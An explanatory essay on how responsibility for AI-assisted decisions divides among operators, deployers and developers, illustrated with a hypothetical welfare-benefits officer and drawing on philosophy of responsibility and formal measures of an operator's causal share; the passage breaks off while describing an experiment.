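# Can the human operator be held responsible for an AI decision?

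## How people are placed in AI decisions and what it means to hold them responsible

Public agencies, hospitals, banks and employers use artificial intelligence to help decide who gets a benefit, what a scan shows, who can borrow money and whom to interview. Many of them have a person, the operator, who either approves the system's recommendations or watches the system and steps in. When a decision is wrong, the operator is often the first to face questions. The organisation that builds the system (the developer, or "provider" in EU law) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer) also affect the result. The deployer sets the operator's training, workload and authority. People disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the operator, partly because operators' jobs differ so much and partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

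In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system reads applications for welfare support and recommends whether to grant or refuse each one. An officer signs off 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. Sixty of them are refusals. Occasionally a refusal is wrong. The system might count a one-off payment as monthly income, for example, so that a family that qualifies for support does not get it.

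### In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

The officer is "in the loop", meaning that no recommendation takes effect until the officer acts on it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase combines ideas from three sources: from aviation, a user who must prevent accidents; from the debate on autonomous weapons, a person who authorises grave actions; and from machine learning, a person whose corrections help train the model.

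The usual three-way division also comes from the weapons debate. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, sorted robotic weapons by how much a human is involved in each attack. An in-the-loop weapon uses force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. In the benefits office, an on-the-loop system would send its own decision letters while the officer watched a screen and could stop any of them. An out-of-the-loop system would send the letters with nobody watching.

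The first two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If an officer in the loop goes to lunch, the applications wait, but if the officer is on the loop, the refusals still go out. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) uses this difference to define a person as on the loop when the process yields a decision by default and the person can only prevent, modify or override it. The definition doesn't settle the case of an operator who watches carefully and deliberately lets a decision pass. That operator has added nothing causally, but it would be odd to treat the choice as if nobody had made it.

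An operator can hold a position without having any of the power that its label suggests. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervisor had too little control to matter. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view of office work. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats a decision as in effect automated if the operator accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) deliberately take the opposite approach. They count anyone who takes part in a particular algorithmic decision as in the loop, including supervisors and rubber-stampers, because the laws they study keep putting people there without checking that they can do the job.

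A finer division is based on what the operator's input can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a route planner. A driver who receives one route and can only take it or ignore it is a "trivial monitor". A driver who picks from several routes performs an "endpoint action". One who answers the planner's questions while it works, and may end up on a train instead, has an "involved interaction" with it. On this scheme, a benefits officer whose screen offers only "approve" and "stop" is a trivial monitor, even though no refusal takes effect without the officer's click. An officer who can turn a refusal into a grant has much more power, though a job title would not show the difference.

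Participants in the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that having a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to on-the-loop supervision as confidence in the systems grows. Ordinary customers can now be operators too, because commercial AI agents stop to request the user's approval while carrying out multi-step tasks on their behalf.

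### Why organisations and legislators want a person there

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin reconstructs why lawmakers require human oversight. On this reasoning, a machine may err, so a human should be present to intervene, correct the error and bear the responsibility, and the prospect of bearing it should make people take precautions. Htin objects that lawmakers then require a person to be present but neglect that person's capacity. Such requirements are common, and Crootof and colleagues cite a count of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government.

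Michigan's experience gives the reasoning some support. The state's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS to identify fraud, charge claimants and begin to seize their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the reviewers helped. Even if they did help, a 44% error rate means their review was a weak safeguard for claimants.

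Crootof and colleagues describe three further motives organisations have for involving a person, which have little to do with accuracy. The first is to escape regulation. In the United States, software usually avoids the approval process for medical devices if it supports a health professional's decision and the professional can review the basis for its suggestions. The team behind Sepsis Watch, a hospital warning system at Duke University, worked with regulators to make sure that it would not need approval. The second motive is to shift liability, since a doctor who follows a wrong suggestion is more likely to be liable than the company that wrote the software. The third is to protect decisions from legal challenge. Teachers in Houston successfully challenged an opaque scoring algorithm on the ground that it denied them due process, and such claims are harder to win when an official has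 taken part in the decision.

None of these three purposes requires the person to be any good at catching errors.

### Nine roles for one person

People are included in AI decisions for different reasons, so they have different jobs. Crootof and colleagues list nine of these jobs and note that one person often holds several at once.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
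| Corrective | Fix factual errors, adapt a general result to an unusual case, counter bias | A doctor adjusts a risk score that assumes a transfusion the patient would refuse |
| Resilience | Take over, or shut the system down, when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot starts a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | An official explains a refusal of parole |
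| Dignitary | Make sure that people do not face a machine alone | A judge, with or without a risk score, passes sentence |
| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | A physician keeps the final say on a diagnosis |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | An employee signs a form that nobody will read |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A trader has to approve each high-speed trade |
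| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | A driver stays in the cab of an automated truck |
| Interface | Help people to use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result |

The roles require different powers. To correct errors, the officer must be able to change the outcome. To justify a refusal, the officer must know why the system recommended it, but doesn't necessarily need the power to change it. To bear liability, the officer may only need to hold the position.

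So a person can succeed in one role while failing in another. Suppose the officer clicks "approve" 200 times without opening a file. The officer has filled the stand-in role by supplying a signature, and the office has a name to give to an angry claimant. The office has also preserved a job and added some friction, since each refusal takes longer than it would by machine alone. But the officer has corrected no errors. Conversely, an officer might spot most of the bad refusals but be unable to tell a claimant in plain words why a sound one was sound.

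The roles can also conflict. Crootof and colleagues point out that saving doctors' jobs is not worthwhile if the doctors then injure more patients than the software would have, and that professions tend to present protecting jobs as correcting errors. They use the term "warm body" for the role of keeping people employed, whereas Htin applies it to any operator who lacks influence over the result.

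Accountability is the role that matters most for blame. Crootof and colleagues write that an operator might legitimately bear responsibility for a final decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. An operator who lacks these can still be blamed, as a "liability sponge" or as what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. An organisation can put either kind of operator in the accountability role, and the two arrangements look much the same in a formal description.

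### Four senses of "responsible"

"The officer was responsible for the refusal" could mean at least four things. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish them in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, using a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The wrongful refusal of the family with the one-off payment can illustrate all four.

Causal responsibility is the part someone played in bringing about an outcome. The officer's click was a cause because the refusal could not take effect without it. But Porter and colleagues define a cause broadly, as any necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. By that test, the developer's faulty handling of income data and the office's decision to install the system were also causes. The software can be a cause too, although Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot bear legal or moral responsibility.

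Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a job. The officer has a duty to check recommendations, and the officer's manager has a duty to organise the work so that the officer can check them. A person may have a duty on paper but no means of fulfilling it, so Porter and colleagues propose tests of whether an employer has assigned a duty properly: it should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the abilities and support available, and not clash with the person's other duties. An instruction to verify every file fails the last two tests if it comes with a daily target that leaves no time to read the files.

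Legal liability means that the law requires someone to pay compensation for a harm or be punished for it. A party can be liable without having been careless. Under the common-law rule of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for certain wrongs of its employees. If a court found the officer negligent, the office could therefore owe the family money even if only the officer was careless.

A person who is morally responsible for a decision can appropriately be blamed for it or asked to justify it. Moral responsibility depends, roughly, on what the person knew and could control. Suppose the manager had read a dozen reports of the same income error and told staff to keep approving. Even though the manager never handled the family's file, the family would have much more reason to be angry with the manager than with an officer who had heard nothing about the error.

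In this refusal, the officer, the developer and the office are all causes, but the officer has the duty to check, the office may owe the debt, and the manager may deserve most of the blame. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for liability and for moral responsibility, but never sufficient for either. Vicarious liability does not fit this rule perfectly, because the employer is liable for harm caused mainly by the employee. Much confusion after an accident comes from mixing up these senses of responsibility. People may conclude that the officer is to blame because the officer pressed the button and had the job of checking, but that conclusion can be false even when both premises are true.

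### Three versions of the benefits officer

The bare description leaves out facts needed to tell whether the conclusion is true for the officer. Three versions of the case supply those facts, and in each the officer has the same screen and the same formal power to turn a refusal into a grant.

In the first version, the officer knows the benefit rules, has been trained in how the system tends to go wrong, and has time. There are two hundred files on an ordinary day, but the officer can spend an hour on a doubtful one and leave any unfinished at five o'clock until the morning, without consequences for anybody.

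The second officer is just as free to slow down but has had no training in the benefit rules or the system's weaknesses. More time on the file of the family with the one-off payment would not help much, because the officer does not know that such payments should not count as monthly income.

The third officer has the same training as the first, but 200 files a day is a target here, and the office penalises staff who fall behind. The 2.4 minutes per file is an average, so the officer can spend more time on some files and less on others. Five minutes for each of the 60 refusals would take five hours and leave 77 seconds for each of the 140 grants. Eight minutes for each refusal would take the whole day. An officer who finds several difficult cases in one morning must therefore rush others or accept the penalty.

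The second and third versions have counterparts in real welfare offices. The EDPS describes a system that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. Many employees who were supposed to review the notices processed them without doing so properly, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

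The first version is closer to what regulators recommend. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, lists qualified staff, training on known failures, a maximum workload per shift and authority to halt the system without fear of reprisal. It also advises institutions to look for root causes instead of scapegoats after a failure.

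In each version, whether the officer could have caught the error is a separate question from whether it is fair to blame the officer for missing it. The first officer might study a file carefully and still miss a well-hidden mistake, which is hardly a reason for blame. The second could not have recognised the income error, but might have told a manager that the job needed someone with training. The third could have caught it by working more slowly and taking the penalty, but people will disagree about how large a penalty an employee should have to accept for a stranger's sake.

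## What an operator must know, control and choose to be morally responsible

A driver who faints at the wheel has no control over the car, and a driver who turns into oncoming traffic because vandals have moved a road sign has no way of knowing that the turn is wrong. Both may cause a crash, but neither deserves blame. Most accounts of moral responsibility therefore add conditions about control and knowledge to causation. Criminal and negligence law have their own versions of both conditions.

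Porter and colleagues, drawing on Aristotle, state the control and knowledge conditions in a form that suits an operator. People meet the control condition if they could practically have chosen not to cause the harm, for example because they were not under duress. They meet the knowledge condition if they were not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. If they meet both, it is fair to ask them for their reasons. They are to blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people owe one another. A benefits officer who understood a file, was free to change the result and approved a refusal for a good reason owes the family an explanation but is not to blame.

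An officer who decides alone from a paper file usually meets both conditions. The conditions are harder to meet for someone who approves a machine's output, and some philosophers think that with certain machines nobody meets them.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines, which come with a manufacturer's manual describing what they will do. The operator can therefore predict the machine's behaviour, and accepts responsibility by switching it on. For everyday objects, a shared understanding of how they behave takes the place of the manual. People who burn their house down with a candle that burned normally are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because the shared understanding of candles does not include explosions.

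The argument is that machines which learn while in use upset this arrangement:

1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict what it will do.
2. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules in response to what it meets, so its behaviour no longer depends only on what its makers programmed.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can then predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
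4. So neither of them can justly bear responsibility for it.
5. Society will go on using such machines anyway, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns by trial and error to adjust to the building's traffic, which means it has to make some errors. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually settle on short waiting times overall, but could not have predicted this wait.

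Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion about weapons by ruling out each party that might be held responsible. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, for reasons of its own. The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army about the weapon's limits. A truly autonomous system can also make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon out, as an artillery officer does with shells that may land off target. But the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for its choices. The only remaining candidate is the machine, and nobody can punish it unless it can suffer.

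Sparrow adds a moral premise that Matthias does not use. In a just war, respect for the enemy requires that someone can justly be held responsible for each death. If no one can, using the weapon is wrong.

Matthias's argument requires only that the machine be unpredictable. Sparrow thinks unpredictability is not enough, since artillery shells are unpredictable too. His argument relies on the machine's power to choose, which he admits is somewhat mysterious. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear full responsibility.

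The software in the benefits office has little of either feature. It makes the same mistake about one-off payments every time, and somebody could have found it by testing. If the software stopped learning before the office installed it, Matthias's second premise does not apply to it.

The third premise is also weaker than it looks, because people are often responsible for risks even when they cannot predict the particular harm. A driver who speeds through a village, for example, does not know whom the car will hit. Matthias considers statistical knowledge but dismisses it because a good average does not rule out a particular error. He is right about that, but an office that knew one refusal in fifty was wrong would know enough to be responsible for sending refusals out unchecked, even if it couldn't say which ones were wrong.

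### Whether an operator closes the gap

One remedy is to have a person check the machine's work, but this can defeat the machine's purpose. Matthias discusses an example in a footnote about software that looks for lung cancer. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the developers built the software for places with no senior pathologist. Matthias writes that "nobody would need the machine in the first place" if every machine could have an expert.

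This doesn't necessarily follow, because a benefits office with plenty of qualified officers may still want the software. Checking a recommendation usually takes less time than working out a claim from scratch. But the footnote does identify a real tension between checking carefully and saving time. An office that bought the system to save time has a reason to keep cutting the checks until the officers control very little.

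Sparrow is more optimistic in the short run. He accepts that requiring a human to approve every lethal attack would avoid the problem for a while. He doubts that the requirement would last, because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions, an enemy can attack the communications link, and an army that drops the requirement gains an advantage. He also thinks a version of the problem remains even with a human operator. A fighter pilot's computer interprets radar data and displays icons that mark other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision to fire, but if the computer has marked a friend as a foe, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible for the result. An officer whose screen shows only that a family's income is too high is in much the same position.

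Adding an operator therefore closes the responsibility gap only if the operator meets the conditions that everyone else failed to meet. Otherwise, it only adds someone who would be blamed unfairly.

### Replies that deny the gap

Some philosophers think others have concluded too quickly that no one is responsible. A commander may not choose the weapon's target, but does choose whether to launch it, where, and within what limits. On this view, being in command is a kind of control over whether harm occurs. The manager in the benefits office has that kind of control if he or she can suspend automated refusals, even without opening a file.

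In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard denies that AI has created a responsibility gap. Both the pessimists, who want to restrict AI, and the optimists, who want to bridge the gap, assume that it has. Tigard argues that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. That seems right about part of the practice, since people can demand an explanation or a repair even where resentment would be out of place, but it does not follow that somebody always deserves blame.

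Kiener (2025) disagrees with Matthias and argues that there is an abundance of responsibility, meaning that many people are responsible for the harm an AI system causes. This describes the wrongful refusal well, since the developer, the office, the manager and the officer may all have played a part, and each can blame the others. Dividing responsibility among them is then difficult, and formal models are meant to quantify the operator's share.

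One can also accept that gaps exist but doubt that they are so bad. In Matthias's example of a harmless gap, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, where radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are even welcome, because delegating tragic choices to a machine can spare people a burden. But the benefits officer's choice was not tragic, because there was a correct answer and giving it would have wronged nobody. A compensation fund could pay the family without anyone being blamed, though the family would probably still want somebody to explain what happened.

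### Meaningful human control

In debates about weapons, the usual view is that an operator must have "meaningful human control" rather than merely be present. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace this phrase to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and note that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential philosophical account. It adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, on which people control an action if the process that led to it would have responded to strong reasons to act differently and was their own. Phobias, potent drugs and coercive threats can make people unresponsive to reasons. Brainwashing leaves them responsive, but to someone else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements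 to a whole arrangement of people and machines, calling the first tracking and the second tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its decisions would change if those reasons or facts were relevantly different. One image classifier did well at telling wolves from huskies in its pictures by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits system that treats every deposit as monthly income has the same flaw. Most of its results are right because most applicants' deposits are income, but when a family sells its car, the system counts the proceeds as income and refuses the claim. An officer who asks where the money came from can reconnect the decision to the reason for the rule.

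Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands its capabilities and possible effects and also understands that others may justly blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how an organisation can fail this test even though everyone in it means well. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon, so nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. The same could happen with the benefits system. Its engineers know how it treats deposits but expect an officer to check them, while the officer expects to answer for mistakes but assumes the income figure is correct.

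This account assesses the arrangement as a whole, so the person at the screen need not be the one in control. A manager or designer may have the necessary understanding instead. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control and is to blame for the result. Judging the operator therefore requires conditions that apply to the operator.

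### Four conditions for the person at the screen

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give four such conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. These are their requirements for a person to oversee an AI system effectively, by which they mean being able to reduce its risks.

The operator needs causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference. A stop button that does nothing is a "pseudo-option". The operator also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it, though not everything. The third requirement is self-control, the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone who has gone without sleep may lack it, and so may someone whose job of watching self-driving cars is so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention. Finally, the operator needs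 fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who supervises a university admissions system may meet the other three conditions and still override fair results.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible when they have power, knowledge and self-control. On their account, an operator is effective when they are morally responsible and also have fitting intentions. This helps to separate an operator's ability to catch errors from whether it is fair to blame them. An officer who cannot recognise errors may let through as many as one who does not bother to look for them, but only the second can fairly be blamed.

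All the conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. A more serious problem is that their definition of responsibility covers only the person's state at the time. They list intoxication among the things that remove self-control. Taken literally, the definition would imply that an operator who arrives drunk is not responsible for the errors that follow, so it needs a rule about earlier choices.

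### The untrained officer

The three versions of the benefits officer differ in which of these conditions they meet. The officer with training and time meets the conditions on power, knowledge and self-control, and so has no excuse for signing refusals without reading them.

The untrained officer can change a refusal to a grant but does not know when to do so. A person needs a reason to doubt a recommendation in order to contest it, and philosophers distinguish two kinds. One is evidence that the conclusion is false, such as a bank letter showing that the payment was a one-off. The other is evidence that the source is unreliable in cases like this, such as a memo warning that the system miscounts lump sums. The untrained officer might have the bank letter but not see why it matters, and the office never sent the memo.

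Ignorance can excuse people because we blame them for how they treat others. An officer who approves a refusal in the honest belief that it is correct has shown the family no disrespect. But ignorance excuses only people who are not to blame for it, which is why Porter and colleagues ask what the person could reasonably have foreseen. Nobody could reasonably expect this officer to work out the rule on lump sums unaided. But if ten families telephone with the same complaint, the officer knows there is a question to ask and that someone in the building may have the answer. From then on, the officer is excused for not knowing the rule but not for failing to ask about it.

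An operator's lack of training excuses only the errors that training would have revealed. If an applicant's file contains another applicant's bank statements, anyone who opens it can see the problem without training.

### The rushed officer

The rushed officer, who has a daily target to meet, knows the benefit rules, including that lump sums are not income, but may miss the lump sum on page nine of this particular file. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure mainly as a threat to knowledge, and as a threat to power only in extreme cases, such as when an operator has a split second to press a button. Whether the officer is to blame for ignorance caused by hurry depends on whether they could have been expected to slow down.

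The penalty for falling behind matters here. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a production line for no reason. Slowing down is a real option for the rushed officer, but the production line example does not help much, because halting the line would be pointless, whereas the officer should read the file. Porter and colleagues' condition, that a person could *practically* have chosen otherwise, fits better, because the officer's excuse is rarely that they could not have slowed down and more often that they could not fairly have been expected to.

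How good that excuse is depends on what the officer and the applicant each stood to lose. The risk of losing a small bonus is a poor excuse for a refusal that leaves a family unable to pay its rent. The risk of dismissal is a much better one, at least for an officer with children and no savings. The excuse is weaker if the officer sees that a particular refusal is wrong and approves it to stay on target, because the officer is then deliberately wronging that family. It is easier to excuse the risk an officer takes when they know only that a few of the day's 200 decisions are probably wrong.

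Even heavy pressure excuses the officer less if there was an easy and safe alternative. The officer might have been able to mark a file as unread, or to tell the manager in writing that nobody can check 200 files properly. Some errors need no excuse because they result from a sensible use of time. For example, the officer might let a wrong grant through after hurrying through the grants to spend most of the day on the refusals, where errors hurt applicants more.

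Chiodo and colleagues list ways in which human oversight fails, classing "lacking courage" as a human failure and inappropriate workplace requirements as an external pressure. The rushed officer's silence could fit either category. An investigator who chooses between them is also deciding how much courage the office was entitled to expect from its staff.

Choice and knowledge are also hard to separate in people's own experience. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Such feelings can be mistaken, since an operator may feel blameless even after ignoring a clear warning.

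### Blame for an earlier choice

A critic could accept all this and still blame both officers. The untrained officer took a job without knowing how to do it. The rushed officer agreed to the target and signs a daily statement that the files have been checked. The critic argues that people who knowingly put themselves in a position where they cannot do their duty should not be excused because they cannot do it.

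People usually hold drunk drivers responsible for a crash, even if they were in no state to avoid it, because they had earlier decided to drink and drive. Philosophers say that the responsibility traces back to that decision, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven named their tracing condition after this idea. They also discuss pilots, who have a duty to check their aircraft before flying. A pilot who could have made the check but skipped it, and then finds that the automated systems leave no way to avoid a collision, may be responsible for the collision. But pilots also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so if the pilot did nothing wrong, the responsibility may trace back to one of them instead. On this view, designers also have a duty to build systems that operators can check without undue difficulty.

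The critic is therefore right about some operators, but only those whose earlier choice also met the knowledge and control conditions. Drunk drivers could foresee the kind of harm they might cause and could have taken a taxi. A clerk whose manager moves them to the AI desk at short notice may have had no way to foresee the harm and no alternative.

| Earlier choice | What traces back to the officer | What traces back to the office |
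|---|---|---|
| Claims to know benefit law and does not | Most of the blame for errors that the knowledge would have prevented | Not checking the claim, if that was easy |
| Takes the job after the manager says that the software handles the rules | Little, until problems become apparent | Giving the job to someone untrained |
| Notices a pattern of wrong refusals and tells nobody | The silence, and the later refusals that a report would have stopped | Any penalty that made reporting risky |
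| Signs unread files as "checked" although there was time to read them | The false statement, and the errors that reading would have revealed | Poor supervision, if the pattern was obvious |
| Signs unread files as "checked" because the target left no time | Part of the blame for the false statement, depending on the penalty | The target, and most of the errors that result |

Signing without reading is wrong in itself, but it does not make the signer responsible for every error in the file. Even if the untrained officer had read the whole file of the family with the one-off payment, the refusal would still have gone out. The family can fairly resent that nobody looked, but they would be wrong to blame the officer's laziness for the lost money.

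Accepting a job that nobody could do properly is not always wrong either. If the rushed officer resigns, the office may hire someone who reads nothing. An officer who stays, catches some of the bad refusals and tells the manager plainly how many files go unread may do the applicants more good than one who leaves with a clear conscience. But the officer who stays must not pretend to have made checks that were skipped.

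The office can still be to blame when the officer is partly to blame. According to Sterz and colleagues, the operator and the deployer are both responsible if both had power, knowledge and self-control with regard to a risk. Sometimes the person who set up the choice is more responsible than the person who made it. In a well-known example from philosophy, a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report the philosopher Frances Kamm's view that responsibility for the killing traces back to the captain. Similarly, an office that sets a target of 200 files makes its officer choose which applicants get a proper reading. The stakes are far lower, and the officer has more ways to avoid the choice than Jim, but in both cases someone else made every option a bad one.

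### Taking on responsibility without being at fault

An organisation could find someone who agrees in advance to be responsible, instead of looking for someone who was at fault. Champagne and Tonkens propose this in reply to Sparrow in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. A person of sufficiently high standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the autonomous machines do. This prior agreement would connect that person to the harm. Ministers already do something similar when they resign over blunders by officials they have never met.

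People can take on duties in this way, such as explaining what happened, apologising for the organisation and putting things right. It is much less clear that they can take on guilt. On Porter and colleagues' account, blame requires that a person fell short of some standard, and promising to answer for a machine does not meet that condition. The proposal gives the victims someone to turn to, which may be most of what they want, but it doesn't make it fitting to resent that person.

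The requirement of high standing matters because a director can turn the post down, gets the rank and pay that come with it, and can order tests or switch the system off. Officers have none of these advantages, yet an office could easily ask them to sign a contract accepting full responsibility for every decision they approve.

Suppose the office introduces this clause halfway through the officer's employment and will dismiss anyone who refuses to sign. A promise made at gunpoint does not bind, but the threat of dismissal is less clear-cut. Employers may legitimately dismiss people who refuse to do their jobs, and most people take jobs because they need the money, which does not remove their ability to consent. It matters more whether the employer was entitled to make this demand. An office that provides training and time may insist that its officers check files carefully and answer for carelessness,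 but it may not insist that an officer without training or time answer for every error, because that duty fails Porter and colleagues' test of being achievable. The threat of dismissal does not change this. The signature might still commit the officer to doing what is possible, such as reporting known errors.

Even an operator's free consent to take responsibility has limits, because the family never agreed to anything. The office owes applicants a proper decision, and it cannot end that duty through a contract with its own employee, just as a landlord still owes tenants safe wiring after the caretaker signs for it.

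## Formal models of the operator's share in a decision

If a developer, an office, a manager and an officer all contribute to a wrongful refusal, an investigator may want to know how large the officer's part was. Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate it. These methods mostly measure causal responsibility, and they can produce opposite results for the same officer. Economists have instead modelled how operators and developers would behave if the law made one or the other pay for the harm.

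### Counting decisive choices

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the person's own choice decisive. In their election example, every winning vote in a 6–5 victory is already decisive, so N is 0 and each of the six voters has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 victory, five others would have to switch sides before a voter's own choice became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

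On this measure, a benefits officer has a responsibility of 1 for every refusal they approve, even if they never open the file, because no refusal takes effect without their click.

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility, to account for what the person knew. Blame is the person's responsibility averaged over all the situations that the person considered possible. Suppose an officer believes that one refusal in fifty is wrong but can't tell which. The officer's degree of blame for approving a wrong refusal is 1/50. If the officer then learns from a memo that half of all refusals involving lump sums are wrong, the degree of blame for approving one of those rises to 1/2. The result depends on whose beliefs go into the average. An officer who avoids reading memos keeps a low score unless the investigator uses the beliefs that a careful officer would have had.

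### The uncertainty that the machine leaves

Douer and Meyer (2018) take almost the reverse approach in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They ask how well an outsider could predict the final action from the machine's output alone. If the prediction would always be right, the operator has added nothing.

They measure uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory. For an event that happens with probability p, the entropy in bits is

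H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two outcomes can have. An event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0. An event that happens 3% of the time has an entropy of only 0.19 bits, because predicting that it won't happen is right 97% of the time.

Let Y be the machine's recommendation and X the operator's action. H(X) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone looks at the recommendation, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The operator's share is

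H(X|Y) / H(X)

The general version of the formula replaces Y with everything the machine has sensed, calculated and selected. The top line equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of recommendation and action taken together. (A later paper by the same researchers misprints this as H(X,Y) − H(X).)

Suppose the benefits system recommends refusing 30% of applications, and the officer follows it in 97% of cases, whether it recommends refusal or approval. The officer then refuses 0.3 × 0.97 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 31.2% of applications, so H(X) is 0.896 bits. Once the recommendation is known, the only uncertainty is whether the officer departs from it, which happens in 3% of cases, so H(X|Y) is 0.194 bits. The officer's share is 0.194/0.896, or about 0.22. An officer who follows the system in only 80% of cases has a share of 0.722/0.958, or about 0.75.

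| What the officer does | Changes per day | H(X) | H(X\|Y) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows 97% of recommendations | 6 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Follows 80% of recommendations | 40 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Tosses a coin for each file | about 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does the opposite every time | 200 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

The formula does not account for why the officer departs from a recommendation. An officer who changes 40 decisions a day at random gets the same 0.75 as one who changes 40 after careful reading, and an officer who decides every case by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score. An officer who reads every file closely and agrees with the system each time scores 0, the same as one who accepts every recommendation without reading the files.

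A more useful officer can even score lower. If an officer lets every grant through and correctly turns six of the 60 refusals into grants, the share is 0.17, compared with 0.22 in the 97% case, although the number of changes is the same.

So the ratio cannot measure moral responsibility, and Douer and Meyer present it as a measure of causal responsibility only. A low share may support an operator's claim to have had little influence, but it may equally come from neglect. An operator who meets the conditions of power, knowledge and self-control described earlier but approves everything unread has a share of 0 and deserves blame for it.

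The measure is more useful for designing jobs. Douer and Meyer calculated that the operator's share is often low even when the operator makes the final decision, because a sensible person relies heavily on a machine that is much better at the task. The share is the same whether the operator must approve an action or only has the chance to stop it, if the operator makes the same choices. A rule that requires a person in the loop therefore doesn't guarantee that the person will contribute much.

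### Theoretical, measured and felt shares

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the formula with what people do. Sixty students played factory inspectors, using the height of a rectangle to decide whether an item was intact or defective. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped, so even a careful look left some doubt. A red or green square showed how a machine had classified the item. Half the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one, and everyone worked with both a weak machine that was right 69% of the time and a strong one that was right 87% of the time. With each machine, they did 50 practice trials and then 50 that counted.

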